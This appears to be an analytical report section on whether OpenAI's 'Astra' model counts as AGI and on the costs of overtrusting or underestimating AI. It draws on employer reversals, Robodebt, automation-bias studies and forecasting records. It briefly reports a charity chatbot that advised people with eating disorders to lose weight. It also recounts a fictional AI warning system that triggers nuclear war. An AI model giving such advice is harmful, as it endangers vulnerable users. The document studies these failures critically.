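To decide whether Astra is fake AGI, we have to specify who the people in power are, what verdict they gave, which tasks count and what success rate is "moderate".

Huang can reasonably be considered a person in power because Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and his decisions affect who gets scarce computing hardware. Brockman also qualifies if a developer's own leaders count. Huang gave an unqualified verdict, while Brockman expressed a personal belief and left the decision to others.

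Investors showed little sign of accepting the claim. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after Huang's post, although those of CoreWeave, a computing company closely tied to OpenAI, rose 15%. Roytburg explains that Halperin looks at interest rates instead because he expects each extra percentage point of economic growth to add roughly one point to real (inflation-adjusted) rates. Investors who expected AI to transform the economy should therefore push those rates up, but Halperin thinks Astra did little to move them. This is evidence about expected growth rather than AGI itself, since investors could believe that AGI exists and still expect firms to take decades to make full use of it.

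Neither Huang's post nor Brockman's remarks specified the tasks Astra was supposed to succeed at. Astra has high success rates on hard mathematics and unfamiliar games, so it is not fake AGI if those are the relevant tasks. If the relevant tasks are the kinds of computer work covered by AutomationBench, Terminal-Bench and Agents' Last Exam, its scores of 41% to 59% seem moderate, but OpenAI gave no human results to compare them with.

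Astra would therefore be fake AGI with respect to Huang's verdict if he used "AGI" to mean a system that can do most office work, and if skilled people did much better than Astra on a fair sample of that work. Huang didn't say what standard he was using, so we can't show that his verdict was wrong by that standard, and the available results don't settle whether it was right by anyone else's. Testing the charge would require a fixed list of jobs, a group of skilled adults to attempt them and a required success rate, all chosen before anyone saw Astra's results.

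### Why the verdicts diverged

Without thresholds for AGI, people could agree about Astra's scores and still disagree about whether it was AGI. Commercial interests may partly explain why some people chose to make strong claims. The Next Web points out that Astra is an advertisement for the Nvidia chips that trained it, and Huang promised in his post that 400,000 more were coming. OpenAI was valued at more than $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Walsh told Information Age that OpenAI needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

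People's interests don't predict their verdicts very well, though. Altman had at least as much to gain as Brockman but said a declaration of AGI would have no significance. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay that called for extreme caution and predicted that voluntary slowdowns would become common. The people who judged the claim had interests too. Marcus had a public bet and a reputation as a sceptic. Forrester said Astra had fulfilled the forecast in a report, and it sells advice based on that report.

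Attention to Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result also made the model look more different from earlier ones than it did on some broader measures. The published ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.9% for Astra, partly because of the new harness. On the Intelligence Index, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks, Astra scored 61.2, compared with 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* describes large gains in coding despite the nearly unchanged overall score. Astra also trailed Fable 5.1, by 57.2% to 65.0%, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions.

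Some people also attributed one system's abilities or failures to another. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI presented a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and that Astra helped to formalise and verify it. The proof shows what OpenAI's systems could do together, but not that Astra could have found it alone.

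Halperin made the same kind of mistake in the opposite direction. To illustrate how far AI was from AGI, he described asking GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, a task that took three hours of supervision. That is a fair complaint about GPT-5.6, but he would have had to repeat the task with Astra to learn anything about Astra.

With later models, the scores changed more than the disagreement did. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but in Hong's test it still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees. An executive could cite the perfect score as proof that AGI had arrived, while a manager staffing an office could reasonably give more weight to Hong's result.

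## What follows when people in power misjudge a system

People in power can misjudge a system in either direction. False acceptance means treating a system as AGI when its success rates don't justify doing so, which is how a fake AGI comes about. False refusal means dismissing a system that can do what its supporters say it can. Here, false refusal also includes cases where an official is right that a system isn't AGI but badly underestimates it, because the consequences are much the same.

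### How mediocre AI could do great harm

A fictional scenario written in 2025 describes a society ruined by mediocre AI that its leaders believe in. In it, a company called Vastum buys an architecture firm and replaces 99% of the architects with a chatbot. A property developer uses the chatbot to design a block of flats that looks splendid on screen. The design has no boiler room, and its ventilation suits a drier climate, so the flats fill with mould. The developer still makes a bigger profit than usual because the design was so cheap. A housing shortage leaves the residents little choice but to live there.

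The argument behind the story has five steps:

1. Leaders judge AI by what they can see, such as an attractive 3D model, and overlook the parts of an expert's job that they know nothing about.
2. They replace experts with AI because it is cheaper and other people pay for its mistakes.
3. They dismiss experts who object as people protecting their own jobs.
4. Mistakes go uncorrected because few people who would notice them remain, and companies blame the failures on something else.
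5. Leaders give AI more and more dangerous work until one mistake is catastrophic.

In the story, a nuclear war begins when an AI warning system mistakes escaped balloons for missiles. The system had done well in more than a million hours of simulations, but even a perfect record wouldn't have ruled out false alarms. A system that raised a false alarm once every 38 years on average would have about a 5% chance of getting through a million hours without one. The simulations also couldn't cover situations nobody had thought of.

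The story's author says it is not a forecast and considers the scenario very unlikely, without giving a probability. The scenario would require better AI than existed in 2025, a much more trusting public, and a small group of rich people powerful enough to ignore voters. The author expected a public backlash to prevent it well before it got that far, but finds it more plausible than the usual scenarios about superintelligence because it needs less capable AI and could happen even if the AI was trying to help.

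The evidence cited for the scenario is real, but it supports only the early steps. An American eating disorders charity announced that a chatbot would replace its staff, and the chatbot advised people with eating disorders to lose weight. A healthcare algorithm used past spending as a measure of illness. Less money had been spent on black patients, so it selected fewer than half as many of them for extra care as it should have. These cases show that organisations give automated systems work the systems do badly, but not that the errors persist across a whole society. The charity, for example, withdrew its chatbot soon afterwards.

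The author also doubted that language models were good at original mathematics, which later results have disproved. The argument still holds, because it depends on leaders overestimating what AI can do, which could happen at any level of ability.

### Employers that changed their minds

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. According to ITPro, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Staff told their union that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, as it recounts in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised and told Information Age that its assessment had been an error. Quartz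 (2026) blames the bot for the rise in calls, but the bank's statement did not.

Like the leaders in the story, the bank overestimated its bot, but the correction took only weeks. Staff could see how many calls were coming in, and their union could challenge the bank's figures.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistants were doing the work of about 700 people. By May 2025 it was recruiting people again, after its chief executive said the AI approach had led to "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*).

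Over three years, Ford hired 350 veteran engineers to train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that weren't working, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026). Ford is often cited as another company that had to rehire the people AI had replaced, but only some of these engineers were former employees, and others came from its suppliers. An executive admitted that Ford had "mistakenly" expected AI and adjusted design requirements to be enough to produce a high-quality product, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

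By mid-2024, recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year, but recalls have many causes and nobody has shown how much of the cost was due to AI. In June 2026, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality, up from tenth a year earlier. Its remedy was to add experts while keeping the AI, and it still uses AI cameras to inspect parts in 33 plants.

A high success rate can also mislead an employer if the failures are mostly in the most important cases. Quartz reports that an AI system at IBM handled about 94% of human resources requests, but the other 6% included situations that needed ethical judgment. If a system answers 94 questions about holiday dates correctly and mishandles six complaints of harassment, the employer can learn little about the harm from its success rate.

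Nobody knows how common such reversals are. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work, but added that the wider economy had influenced most of the recent cuts. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants…* (Bussewitz, 2026) quotes an executive at SHL, a company that develops employment tests, saying that companies don't always publicise their reversals, so news reports probably miss some. News reports also give a one-sided picture, because a company whose AI works well has no reversal to report.

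A welfare office lacks one reason that companies have to correct their mistakes, because its claimants can't go elsewhere. From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to compare welfare payments with tax records. Staff had previously investigated discrepancies between the two themselves. The software spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, so someone who had worked all summer and rightly claimed benefits in winter could receive a demand for repayment.

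Claimants and lawyers objected for years before the government stopped relying on this method in 2019. In 2020 it agreed to repay A$721 million collected through about 470,000 debts. The software did simple arithmetic, and nobody mistook it for AGI. But the scheme comes closer than the company cases to the story's fourth step, because the people it harmed had little power to make officials listen.

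### When the person checking trusts the machine

A moderately successful system may be safe to use if someone checks its work, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over better evidence, makes such checks less effective. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column below combines the two results in that proportion.

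| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Overall, if 30% of suggestions are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions alone would have been right 70% of the time. Inexperienced radiologists who saw them did worse than that, and very experienced ones did hardly any better. Radiologists might trust a real product less, especially if they had already seen it fail. Still, a hospital that assumed its doctors would catch most of the machine's errors would have been badly wrong here.

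The psychologists Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a similar effect with chatbots. According to PsyPost, people answered about 46% of questions correctly on their own, 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong. Across all the experiments, with 1,372 participants, people accepted the chatbot's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Rewards for accuracy didn't remove the effect.

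These figures also show that people can lose accuracy by refusing to use a fallible system. If a chatbot is right 60% of the time and people respond to it in the same way, they will get 0.6 × 71 + 0.4 × 31, or 55%, of their answers right, compared with 46% alone and 60% for the chatbot itself. They would do better than working alone if the chatbot was right more than about 38% of the time. So over-trust can waste much of a system's value without making it harmful on average. A better average matters less, however, if the extra errors are missed cancers.

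Showing people the machine's reasons doesn't reliably help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, and that people defer to a machine more when its answers are harder to verify. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following bad advice from failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. An official who reviews only the cases a system flags can't catch the second kind of error.

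### Forecasters who expected too little

The case against refusal begins with evidence that people have underestimated AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

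| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
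| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

When Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems. A research agency that shared Marcus's view would have had no plan for this.

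Todd's review doesn't show that AI could already replace the staff companies were dismissing. Most of the forecasts were about test scores and revenue. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by this point. The same person could therefore underestimate next year's models while overestimating how much call-centre work this year's models could do.

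AI company leaders were the main exception, because they were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that advances they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. That is an impressive record for a forecaster, but a company that has already dismissed its staff can't easily wait another year for the technology.

Governments can be unprepared even if they accept that AI is improving. In September 2025, about 80 people from government, research and industry met at the US Capitol to discuss AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that speakers thought the US government lacked the capacity to respond to more general and autonomous systems. They warned that even partial advances in reasoning could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, co-organised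 and helped fund the event, so the participants may have been more worried than most experts.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that governments need years to build up retraining programmes and find money for better unemployment insurance. If they wait until AI has displaced many workers, the help will come too late for those who lose their jobs first.

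### When one success is enough

Each failure usually harms an employer, but an attacker who can keep trying may need to succeed only once, as in the earlier example of the power company's network. The attacker also doesn't need an expert to check the results, because getting into the network shows that an attempt worked.

An attacker's decision to use a system depends on the average cost of a success, which is *c* ÷ *p* dollars if each attempt costs *c* dollars and succeeds with probability *p*. At $20 an attempt and a 2% success rate, a success costs $1,000, so the system is already well worth using if a break-in is worth $50,000. Raising the success rate to 60% would cut the cost to about $33. That improvement would matter greatly to an employer but would hardly affect the attacker's decision. A government that dismissed the system as too unreliable to be AGI would be using the wrong test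 of how dangerous it is.

This reasoning doesn't apply to every threat. Making a pathogen requires materials and laboratory work, so each attempt is expensive, and a failure may injure the attacker or alert the police. Defenders can also make digital attempts harder to repeat, for example by blocking an attacker after a few failures.

### Which error is worse?

The costs of the two errors fall on different people and appear at different times.

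| | False acceptance | False refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Who bears the cost** | Customers, claimants and dismissed staff, and sometimes the organisation itself | People who would have benefited from the system, and anyone harmed by a danger that nobody prepared for |
| **How soon the error shows** | Within weeks if staff can see the failures, as at the Commonwealth Bank; after years if the victims have little power, as with Robodebt | Perhaps never, if the loss is a missed benefit; suddenly, if it is an attack |
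| **Whether it can be undone** | Often, if the staff and their skills are still available; not if someone has died | Often, by adopting the system later; not after a successful attack |

In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), the political scientist Jon Lindsay worries more about false acceptance in national security. He fears that governments will start wars because they expect too much from AI, spend money on it that should go to people, and have officers who rely on it too much. He puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at about zero. His warning about overconfident generals doesn't depend on that estimate, and a general who accepted both might neglect attacks by systems that fall well short of AGI.

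Let *p* be the probability that a system is as capable as its supporters claim, *A* the loss from wrongly acting on the claim, and *R* the loss from wrongly refusing to. Acting on the claim has the lower expected loss when

*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *R*)

Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 30% chance that a system can handle benefit claims as well as its staff. If wrongly handing over the work would do nine times as much harm as wrongly keeping it with staff, the ministry should be at least 90% sure before handing it over, so it should refuse. Suppose the ministry also thinks there is a 30% chance that the system can break into its network. If failing to prepare would do 19 times as much harm as preparing unnecessarily, it should prepare at any probability above 5%, including this one.

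False acceptance is usually worse than false refusal when an institution is deciding whether to give a system power over people. The reverse is usually true when it is deciding whether to prepare for a dangerous ability. The institution can avoid both errors by withholding power from the system and still preparing for the ability.

Estimates of the potential losses can be misleading. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that a large enough imagined catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. The harm from too much caution is also easy to miss, because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. The paper therefore favours investments that would be useful whether advanced AI arrives soon or much later, such as government staff who can test AI systems.

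### Safeguards against both errors

A threshold helps most if the institution states it before seeing the results. The Commonwealth Bank could have announced that it would cut jobs only if calls to staff fell by a set amount for three months without longer waiting times. That would have prevented it from acting on an early impression and given a sceptical manager a result to accept. Reaching the threshold should prompt a decision rather than automatic action, because circumstances may have changed. Somebody has to be responsible for that decision, since AI has passed many once-remarkable milestones without much change in policy.

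Outside testing protects an institution from a seller's optimism and from its own staff's reluctance. The DAF-AGI audit can help identify independent testers because it examines who certifies a verdict and who profits from it. The testers should examine the staff and the system together, because experiments on automation bias show that a person's presence doesn't guarantee a useful check. They could put 20 deliberately wrong drafts among 200 and count how many the caseworkers catch. If they catch only nine, the ministry can't rely on them to correct the system's mistakes.

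Reversible deployment means introducing a system so that the institution can undo it. The Commonwealth Bank could offer the 45 employees their existing jobs because it changed its mind quickly. A company that waits a year may find its former staff have moved on, and the SHL executive quoted by Bussewitz says that many don't want to return to an employer that laid them off. It is safer to run the system alongside the staff for a trial period and keep enough experts afterwards to take over if it fails. A public body should also let people appeal to an official before it collects a debt or stops a payment, because a refund years later doesn't undo the hardship.

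A refusal should be reversible too. AI's score on FrontierMath rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months, so a ministry that rejects a system should set a date to test its successors against the same threshold.
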